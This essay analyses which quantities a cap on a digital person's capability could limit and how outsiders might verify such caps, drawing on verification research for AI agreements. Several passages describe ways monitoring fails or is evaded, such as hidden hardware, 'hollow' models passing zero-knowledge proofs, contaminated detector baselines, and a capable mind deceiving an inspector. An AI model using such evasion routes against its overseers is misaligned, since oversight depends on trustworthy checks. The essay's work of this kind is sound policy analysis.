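# What a Cap on a Digital Person's Cognitive Capability Would Actually Limit

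## Digital persons and the dangers a cap is meant to prevent

A digital person is a person whose mind runs as software. Nobody has copied a human mind into a computer, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for decades about what would follow if someone did. Such a mind would escape several biological limits, because whoever controls the hardware could run it faster, copy it or rewrite parts of it. Some of these changes could make one person far more powerful than everybody else. A society worried about this might cap a digital person's capability, and it would then have to decide what to limit.

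Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses the wider term "digital mind" for any mind that runs on a computer. Digital minds include uploads, which are once-human minds that now run as programs, and artificial general intelligences, which engineers design from scratch and whose psychology may have little in common with ours. A digital person is a digital mind of either kind that is also a person. An emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", is a digital person made by simulating a particular human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

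*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as the brain because it runs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

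The danger does not depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had conscious experience.

### What software lets a person change

Sotala surveys ways a digital person could increase their cognitive capability, which are stronger than a human's options of studying, taking stimulants or hiring help. A mind on hardware with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for every second of clock time. Even a 10% speed advantage gives the faster mind more than an extra month every year. More parallel hardware might not speed up thinking, but it could act like a larger working memory, letting the person follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

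Copying has no human counterpart. A child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while a trained digital worker can be duplicated for the price of a second machine. Copying also makes self-modification less risky. An emulation could edit its simulated neurons to mimic a drug or surgery, test the change on thousands of copies, watch them for a long time and keep only the versions that turned out well, though the copies it deleted might have objected. It could also save its state when rested and return to it whenever it grew tired.

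### How far brain emulation has come

To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity, map its wiring, and run a model of both in a real or virtual body. Mapping has advanced fastest. Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Maps of mammalian brains cover only samples. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A mapped human sample is similar in size, and people had fully proofread 104 of its some 16,000 neurons.

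No one has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts have covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the neurons in *C. elegans*.

In March 2026, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his San Francisco startup, Eon Systems, had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, and he claimed "91% behavior accuracy". He added that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so his team could not trace the real motor neurons, and that the model could not form long-term memories. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the more damaging objection that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on. Even a random generator could produce fly-like behavior with such a body.

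The brain model itself is more substantial than the video. It comes from work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates the model's measured inputs from its assumptions. The map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Machine learning predicts each synapse's transmitter from images. Every neuron in the model has the same firing threshold and time constant, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Even so, when the model's sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a fly does when it touches sugar. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and refuted others.

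A newer map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, including its equivalent of the spinal cord, prompted more online demonstrations. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how they worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration, for instance, had said that the system was overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

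Wiring alone accounts for some of a brain's function. Showing this is progress, but it is far from emulating a person. The most important thing still missing here is learning. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, notes that most models keep their synapses fixed and estimates that such a "frozen" emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The largest simulation it cites had 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain, and ran on 14,000 graphics processors at roughly 1/120 of real-time speed.

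Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Estimates for humans are usually longer. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The 2026 memo predicts that artificial general intelligence will arrive before then. If that is right, the first digital persons may be designed rather than copied from humans, and a cap that only made sense for copied humans would come too late for them.

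### Intelligence is only part of the danger

Sotala gives a reason to doubt that a cap should limit intelligence. On his reading, most definitions of intelligence come down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments by using its mental faculties. Optimization power is broader. It is the agent's general ability to achieve its goals by any means, and it includes allies, resources and the ability to obtain more of both. Dictators have ruled whole countries with ordinary human brains because other people obeyed them.

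Sotala worries that digital minds will come to hold more optimization power than humanity while pursuing very different goals. He adds that they may do so "as a group", in which case no single mind needs to be a genius. A definition of dangerous capability therefore has to include the ability of a person, together with all their copies and tools, to cause harm that the rest of society could not prevent or reverse.

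The definition concerns what a person could do, regardless of what they want. It also makes danger relative to what others can do. A digital person who could overwhelm the computer defences of one decade may be harmless in the next, once the defenders have improved, and the same person becomes more dangerous if everybody else falls behind. A cap that a legislature sets as a fixed number will therefore become too strict or too loose over time.

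### Three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly surpass human minds, which are summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. A digital person could in principle surpass humans in any of these ways, by running faster, making copies of themselves, or changing the design of their mind.

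The three have different "direct reach", meaning each is especially good at different tasks. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person running at ten times human speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Large groups do better on work that divides into parts, but they have to spend some of their effort on communication.

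But Bostrom holds that the three forms have the same "indirect reach". Each could eventually bring about the others, so each could get the same tasks done. A large team of ordinary minds or one very fast researcher could do the research that produces a better mind.

Bostrom makes this claim about superintelligence in general, and applying it to caps is an inference. Suppose a society caps speed but not copying or redesign. Even if the cap is enforced, a person can still reach the dangerous results through a large group or a better design. Capping only copies, or only redesign, leaves the same kind of gap. No cap on the person closes a further gap, because a capable enough person could build a tool that is not a digital person and let it do the work.

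A calculation that Chalmers uses for another purpose illustrates the effect of capping speed alone. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence has a single measure, and imagines machines that need two years of experienced time to design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on by the clock. These intervals sum to 4 years, by which time both speed and intelligence would have passed every finite level, though he notes that physical limits would intervene first. If speed is held at its starting value and nothing else changes, every generation takes two years and intelligence still grows by 10% each time. It doubles in about 15 years and reaches 2.6 times its starting value in 20. The cap on speed delays the growth of intelligence, perhaps by a long time, but sets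 no upper limit on it.

Bostrom's "eventually" could mean months or centuries, depending on how easily one form of superintelligence turns into another, and the evidence on that is poor. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. The commenter did not publish the counts there, but on those figures the extra scientists added almost nothing. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either explanation would make a crowd of copies less alarming than its size suggests, but we can infer little from either about copies who can share an education instantly and edit themselves.

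### Who has proposed limits

Few writers have proposed caps of this kind, but Chalmers considers a similar idea. He suggests that designers might constrain the cognitive capacities of artificial minds so that they do useful work but lack certain features, such as autonomy. A machine that answers questions and has no goals of its own seems safer than one with goals, at least in responsible hands. Chalmers doubts that such systems are feasible, since general intelligence may be the best path to intelligence of any sort. His main objection is that the approach is "likely to be unstable in the long run", because artificial minds with capacities like ours will eventually exist, "if only through brain emulation", and someone will enhance them. He therefore turns to constraining what artificial minds value, although he grants that limited systems might be a useful first step.

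Chalmers's objection counts against a policy of building only limited machines. It has less force against a cap on digital persons, because such a cap would regulate the step he expects, the enhancement of emulations. It is harder to say whether competitors would keep to the cap, and Chalmers expects financial and military rivalry to push against constraints of every kind.

He also finds emulations comparatively reassuring, since they would probably have the basic values of the people they came from, with imperfections that "we understand well". The case for limiting uploads in particular begins with the objection that having human values is not the same as caring about other people. Human societies have always supplemented goodwill with safeguards such as police, courts and locks, which work because no individual greatly outmatches the rest. On this view, a society with uploads should forbid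 most of their digital advantages, perhaps allowing a harmless one such as keeping a backup. If it permits others, it should impose burdens or controls in return: some loss of mental privacy, changes that make the person care more about others, or close supervision by a trustworthy artificial intelligence.

That proposal covers nearly everything and requires a large sacrifice, perhaps a larger one than necessary. If limiting one or two quantities would limit the danger, and an outsider could check those quantities without reading the person's thoughts, most digital persons could keep their privacy and most of their advantages.

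### What a cap has to do

A cap is a limit that a person may not exceed, while a trigger for scrutiny only prompts an official to investigate. For example, a bank that reports large cash deposits still accepts the money. A trigger can rest on a crude measure because the official can clear the innocent. A cap has no such review, so if the number is wrong, a harmless person loses something, possibly the chance to think at the speed they prefer or to remember their own life.

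A cap needs to limit a quantity that tracks dangerous capability, so that limiting the quantity also limits the danger without restricting harmless minds. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements. A ban on running digital persons would contain the danger, but it would also stop every harmless one from running. Harmless minds would be unaffected by a limit of a million years of experienced time per second, but such a high limit would contain very little of the danger.

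Let q be the capped quantity, L the level of the cap, and D a person's dangerous capability. The threshold is the value of D at which society could no longer prevent or reverse the harm. The cap contains the danger if every person with q at or below L stays below the threshold, even when that person pushes everything other than q to its limit. The cap spares harmless minds if few people who would stay below the threshold want or need a q above L. A quantity tracks dangerous capability only if some level L meets both conditions.

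Most quantities look like good candidates for a cap as long as the others stay fixed. Bostrom's argument counts against them once the others can increase. A cap on memory could also restrict harmless minds. Someone who wants to keep a perfect record of a very long life may need an enormous memory but threatens nobody.

No published work appears to compare the candidates side by side; research on emulation, computer science and AI regulation covers them piecemeal. There are six:

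- Computing power is the rate at which a person's hardware does arithmetic, in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.
- Subjective speed is the amount of experienced time a mind passes through per unit of clock time, with an ordinary human at 1.
- Memory is the storage that holds the mind itself and whatever it has learned.
- The number of copies is the count of running minds that descend from one original person, a group known as a lineage (Hanson says "clan").
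- Changes to the mind's design are alterations to how it works, such as a faster learning rule or a new module for reading computer code.
- Measured performance is what the person achieves on tests.

The worked examples start from a reference person, an emulation who needs 10^18 FLOP/s to run at human speed. This is the low end of the range that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom thought most likely in 2008, which Sotala reports as 10^18 to 10^25. A more recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, starts from 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a fairly detailed model of the neurons and reaches roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 after savings in the software. The memo's figures are rough and were worked out with the help of a language model. The reference person is otherwise ordinary, with a subjective speed of 1, a human memory, no copies, an unedited brain and unremarkable test scores.

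## What can be checked from outside without reading a mind

Nobody has built a system for checking a cap on a digital person. The closest existing work concerns agreements between states to limit AI, which raise much the same problem. An operator wants to keep the details of a computation on its own machines secret, while an outsider who distrusts the operator wants to know that the computation stays within agreed limits. Most of the methods in this section come from that work, and it is an inference that they apply to digital persons.

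An outsider could have three levels of access. The first is physical measurement of the hardware and whatever enters or leaves it, such as electricity, heat and network traffic. The second, attested accounting, adds reports that the operator cannot forge about what the machine ran or how many resources it used. At the third and closest level, an inspector reads the mind and tells outsiders only a verdict.

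### Physical measurement

The simplest check is an inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, and use their unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are present. Inspectors can then calculate how much electricity those chips should draw and compare it with the actual draw. A data centre that draws far more than expected may contain undeclared chips. Heat gives a similar check, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat.

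Traffic volume shows how much a person exchanges with the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside to record a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. A secure cluster of computers could later process the hashes together with the data, without showing the data to the verifier. These devices would make it harder to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, though they would not directly stop anyone from running one.

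The outsider has to trust their own instruments and the seals that protect them, and has to be sure that nobody moves chips between visits. They do not have to trust the operator's software, since the sensors are separate from the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include such sensors among six possible layers of verification, but engineers still have to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures or find existing ones that will do. The readings are also crude. The energy cost of an operation varies so much that power draw alone constrains the amount of computing only weakly, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

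### Signed reports from trusted hardware

Attestation is a signed report from trusted hardware stating what program it is running or what resources it has used. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a matching key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not produce them.
2. When a program starts, a protected part of the chip computes the program's hash.
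3. The outsider sends the chip a random number, so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hash and any counters it keeps, such as the number of operations since the last report.
5. The outsider checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.

For an emulation, the approved program would be the simulator, which is separate from the mind it runs. The report would show the outsider which simulator was running and the counter readings, but no memories or thoughts.

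*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the outsider must trust the company that made the chip and the design of the chip's protected region. Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign any report they like. Somebody also has to keep the list of approved programs, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the system also keeps the list.

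Some versions of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, according to Baker and colleagues. But a counter that a hostile operator cannot falsify would need attested monitoring software and protected connections for reading it, and Kimpson and colleagues write that these do not yet exist.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable operator with the resources of a state. A wealthy lineage of digital persons with its own engineers might be more like that operator than like an ordinary cloud customer.

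### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It can show that a computation ran correctly even if the verifier doesn't trust the chip. Xia and colleagues explain how such proofs work for neural networks, and an emulation would need something similar.

The prover first rewrites the computation as equations, so that a correct run gives values that satisfy all of them. The prover then publishes a short fingerprint of its data, called a commitment, and cannot change the data afterwards without the verifier noticing. Many of the equations involve large sums, because matrix multiplication adds up many products. The sumcheck procedure lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In every round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a prover who has cheated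 will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic, the prover uses a table of valid inputs and outputs and shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

Anyone can check the proof within seconds, and its security rests on cryptographic assumptions, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues report that one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, takes 803 seconds to prove on a single A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. The pass involves about 5 × 10^13 operations, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. The reference person uses 10^18 operations every second. At the same rate, proving one second of the person's computation would take one A100 almost six months, and keeping up in real time would take about 15 million of them.

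Proof methods may get faster. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim, made in a blog post without peer review, that it can prove 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, a newer GPU. If that holds up and carries over to emulations, the number of GPUs needed for the proof falls to about 300,000. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full efficiency, so the person could run on 1,000 of them, and the proof would still take 300 times as much hardware as running the person. For large models, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* treats attestation as the better choice in the near term.

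A proof also covers only the statement somebody wrote down. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can use little computation to pass zero-knowledge proofs meant for a real one. A digital person might likewise prove that one program ran correctly while running other parts of their mind elsewhere.

### At least and at most

Cryptographers have good ways to prove that somebody used a resource. In a proof of work, the prover shows that they did a certain amount of computing, usually by solving a puzzle that has no shortcut. A proof of useful work replaces the puzzle with a task that somebody wanted done anyway. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) requires that such a proof take an honest prover little more work than the task itself, and that nobody can produce one without a similar amount of work.

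These proofs establish a minimum for how much computing a person used, but a cap requires evidence of a maximum, which they cannot provide. If a person proves that their one permitted computer was busy all day with permitted work, someone with a hidden second computer can produce exactly the same proof. The same problem arises with storage and with copies, since a person can show that a copy exists but cannot show that there are no others.

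If an outsider knows the total capacity of the hardware a person could use, and can verify how much of it was busy with other people's work, then the person used at most the remainder. For example, if a data centre has a capacity of 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the other tenants prove that they used 1.9 × 10^18, the person had at most 1.1 × 10^18. Some capacity always remains unaccounted for, because real programs never use all of a chip's capacity. Estimating how close a given program can come is one of the open problems that Baker and colleagues list.

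If the person can also reach hidden hardware with capacity H, the bound becomes T + H − W. The outsider does not know H, so establishing an upper bound requires a complete inventory of the hardware. Baker and colleagues likewise divide the verification of AI agreements into checking that the declared computations follow the rules, that they account for everything the known data centres do, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs help verify the declared computations, but they cannot show that no other hardware exists.

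### Hidden hardware

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be and still be found. Satellite images reliably reveal those that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one researcher's test, a classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

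The reference person could therefore live in a building that satellites cannot pick out, and at a tenth of human speed they would fit in the container. Both conclusions depend heavily on assuming 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^25, the top of the range Sotala reports, one person would need ten billion H100s. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so hiding such a person would be impossible.

Sales and ownership records narrow the search. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each equals an H100, together they could run about a thousand copies of the reference person.

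New chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them. An authority could follow every chip from the factory to a registered data centre. It would then have to succeed in finding hidden hardware only once, when the rules take effect. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, and a digital person might run on either. They also expect better algorithms and hardware to keep shrinking the facilities that an authority has to find.

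The outlook is better for known data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that outsiders could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort and new verification hardware. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think states could eventually verify such rules with confidence, but that until researchers make substantial progress, cheats will probably be able to get around features built into chips and devices attached to them.

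*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require owners to switch off hardware that inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that it stays off. A company that runs language models on the hardware would lose money, while a digital person who lives on it would be suspended indefinitely.

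*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. One reason it gives is that somebody could otherwise create, imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone else knowing. So the hardware inventory that a cap needs could also protect the people the cap restricts. Compiling it would be a very large undertaking, because it would have to cover every machine that could house a mind, including the great majority that never do.

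### What measurements give away

Measuring quantity can also reveal content. Kimpson and colleagues list studies in which observers worked out a neural network's structure from a GPU's magnetic field or the traffic on its memory connections. Encryption hides a message's content, but an observer can still see its timing and length.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives an idea of how much a simple sensor can detect. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of a single GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. A detector learned what the current looked like during the work the operator had declared, either running a language model or sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. It also detected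 all 188 training sessions hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector relies on recordings that contain only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

A sensor that can tell one kind of work from another is useful for an AI agreement, but it also threatens a digital person's privacy, because a similar sensor might show whether they are asleep, in conversation or upset. Nobody has tried this on an emulation, and recognising an activity reveals much less than reading a thought would. Still, we should not assume that a digital person's power use reveals nothing about their mind.

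Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, but an outsider checking a cap on a daily total needs only one figure per day. A meter that released only that figure would reveal very little about anyone's mood. Releasing less detail protects privacy, but it also makes cheating harder to notice.

### Inspectors who forget

Working out whether a person is planning an attack takes judgement, so no meter can measure it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that the need for judgement limits what zero-knowledge proofs can do. It studies computations that consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers such as a doctor or a laboratory test, and proves that no method can verify every such computation in zero knowledge, even with far more time than the computation itself takes.

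The argument uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones in which every row has a name. The prover claims to know the name of a row that contains only zeros and wants to keep that name secret. The only way to see an entry is to give the oracle the name of its row. Looking at the secret row therefore requires learning the secret, but a verifier who never looks at it cannot tell an honest prover from one who picked a row at random and lied about its contents. Human judgements are not random numbers, so the theorem does not rule out private checks in every real case. But the same problem arises in ordinary life, because nobody can ask a judge about a thought without telling the judge what it is.

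Chiesa and colleagues get around the problem by having the oracle, here the judge, sign its answers. The prover consults the judge in private, collects the signed replies, and then proves in zero knowledge that they support the claim. The verifier learns only that the replies support the claim, but the judge sees everything the prover asks about, so someone still has to read the relevant part of the mind.

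Bostrom and Shulman suggest that this reader could be a digital mind with full access to a private computer. It would report whether criminal activity was taking place, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could verify how it worked.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a similar use for "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and that end or retire after the workday. Police spurs could study private information and report only the legal violations they find. Two ems could also each put a spur into a "safe", which returns a single bit. Inside, one spur can tell the other everything it knows. If the safe returns yes, the first em has shown the second that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". Hanson expects most ems to regard the end of such a copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves,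 though an inspector who saw it as death would have a serious complaint.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adapts the idea to rival states that do not trust each other's inspectors. Each state contributes copies from a lineage it trusts to a joint monitoring team. An open-source program protects the team from tampering, and all the members can examine the sensory data that reaches them. Each member can independently alert the world to a violation. Messages are public and too short to contain a code. The team also regularly returns to a saved version of itself, so its members bring no secrets back to their states.

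All of these proposals need minds that do not exist yet. A simpler version might arrive sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems could classify computations or test other models without leaking sensitive data.

The person under inspection has to trust that the published code is the code that runs, that only the verdict gets out, and that the inspector's memories have been deleted, which is hard to prove. Everyone else has to trust the verdict. Publishing the code does not fully solve this, because the code could contain a hidden flaw. Bostrom and Shulman warn that jointly building a program to enforce a treaty fails if one side can plant a flaw that the other cannot detect. A very capable person, the kind a cap is mainly meant to limit, might also deceive the inspector or talk it into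 a false verdict.

Even if each verdict is only a yes or no, twenty verdicts can single out one possibility among a million, so an authority that could choose its questions freely might reconstruct a memory without ever seeing it. The law would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. Shulman recognises the larger danger that a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident and use this system to create a permanent totalitarian state, though the same system could also protect a liberal constitution.

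### Does forgetting protect privacy?

Even if the inspector is honest, the verdict is right and the memories are gone, it is still unclear whether the person has lost any privacy.

One can argue that the inspection does not violate anyone's privacy, because it leaves nobody with information to use. People mostly fear exposure because others might use the information to gossip about them, blackmail them or fire them. Bostrom and Shulman seem to have this in mind when they write that inspectors could audit private hardware without any "legitimately private information" leaking to the outside world.

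The opposite answer is that the loss happens during the reading. A stranger who reads your diary and then develops amnesia has still read it. Bostrom and Shulman give this view some support by suggesting that an AI could violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking", for example by working out from ordinary photographs what the person looks like naked. If that is a violation before the AI tells anybody, deleting the image afterwards does not undo it. People who expect inspections may also start to censor their own thoughts, and knowing that the inspector will forget gives them little reason to stop.

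The second answer is more convincing for a digital person. Forgetting prevents others from doing harm with the information, but the person still has to live with somebody entering their mind. An inspector with full access would also see thoughts that the person never chose to express. Some people might accept this in return for permission to exceed a cap, and a court might order it when there is good evidence of a crime. But it would be a serious intrusion as a routine check on everyone, so a quantity that outsiders can verify with a meter or a signed counter has a large advantage over one that requires reading the person's mind.

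## A cap on computing power

Computing power is the obvious place to start. An outsider can estimate how much a data centre computes without learning much about the digital people running in it, and governments already use this measure to pick out AI models that deserve attention. But a cap on computing power could mean several things.

### Rate, lifetime total and learning

A rate cap would limit how many operations a digital person performs per second, while a lifetime cap would limit their total since they began running. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses an A100 chip to show the difference between speed and total work. The chip can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A learning cap would count only the operations that change what the person knows or can do.

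Suppose the rate cap is 10^18 FLOP/s, just enough for the reference person. Someone who thinks at a tenth of human speed needs 10^17 FLOP/s, a tenth of the cap. A person who has lived for a thousand years has the same cap as a newcomer and can keep adding to their knowledge indefinitely. The cap limits a fast learner only if learning faster takes more operations per second.

A lifetime cap has stranger results. The reference person uses about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 80 years. If the law sets the cap there, the slow thinker lasts 800 calendar years but experiences only 80, and anyone who wants to live longer has to stop running when the allowance runs out, however harmless they are. A fast learner learns more from the same allowance. A person with enough hardware could use the whole allowance in one month by running at nearly a thousand times human speed, which would leave society very little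 time to respond. A daily allowance would prevent this, but it would amount to a rate cap averaged over a day.

The idea of a learning cap comes from AI, where training and running are separate stages that take very different amounts of computation. One image classifier took about 10^19 operations to train and needs about 10^10 to classify a picture, according to figures cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). A brain has no such stages, because it changes its synapses while it works. Carlsmith guesses that learning takes no more computation than ordinary signalling between neurons. A naive reading of the brain's energy use suggests that learning less than doubles the total computation.

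To enforce a learning cap on an emulation, an authority would have to decide which of the simulator's operations count as learning and count them separately from the rest. A slow thinker would use up the allowance slowly. If the allowance covers a whole life, a long-lived person would eventually exhaust it and be unable to form new memories, which is a severe penalty for being old. A fast learner might never reach the cap if their speed comes from needing fewer operations per lesson.

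### How much computation a mind needs

Sotala's range for emulations is from 10^18 FLOP/s, the reference person's figure, to 10^25 FLOP/s. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, and nobody knows how much of that brain's biology the simulator must include.

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do whatever the brain can do, given the right software, whether or not it resembles a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a calculation based on the brain's mechanisms. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and modeling each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

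Carlsmith stresses that these figures are rough. He also tried scaling up from the retina, one of the best-understood neural circuits. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations a second. Two newer neural networks that predict retinal cells' signals imply 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. When Carlsmith scaled these three figures to the size of a brain by mass, number of neurons and other measures, his estimates ranged from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

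For minds that engineers design from scratch, Sotala lists estimates as low as 10^11. He reasons that a designer can use any algorithm that works, while the brain evolved to suit the constraints of biology.

Suppose a society sets a rate cap of 10^18 FLOP/s so that emulations can live at human speed. A mind that needs only 10^15 then has room for a thousand times as much thinking. It could use that room to live a thousand years in every calendar year, run copies of itself, or grow larger. If a detailed emulation turns out to need 10^22, a cap high enough to admit it would give the 10^15 mind room for ten million times as much thinking. Lowering the cap to 10^15 would remove this extra room, but the reference person would then take almost three years to experience one day.

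Much of this gap comes from the detail in an emulation. A simulator may have to track chemistry that keeps neurons alive but contributes little to thought, because nobody knows which parts are safe to leave out. Better algorithms add to the gap; Sotala mentions a planning benchmark on which they improved performance about 43,000-fold in 15 years. An emulation might also become more efficient. If the reference person replaced their simulated neurons with a model that needed a thousandth of the computation, and remained much the same person, they could think a thousand times as much with the same number of operations.

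An authority could limit each kind of mind in proportion to the computing power it needs to run at human speed. But the authority would have to find out how each mind works, which takes much closer inspection than metering its computing power. The rule would also give a higher limit to anyone who could pass off an efficient mind as a wasteful one.

### What AI regulators use compute for

Existing rules on AI use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, to trigger scrutiny. The best-known threshold in force in 2026 is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still train and release it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting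 threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the government rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

Both numbers fit AI models but make little sense for people. The reference person would pass the EU figure after 116 days of ordinary life if all their thinking counted as training.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. It correlates with what a model can do, it is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Cloud companies can also check it without seeing the model's design or data. By their estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a high threshold would not affect small developers. But they call the measure a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task,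 fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is loose. They therefore want regulators to follow the filter with tests of the model itself and base most safety measures on the results.

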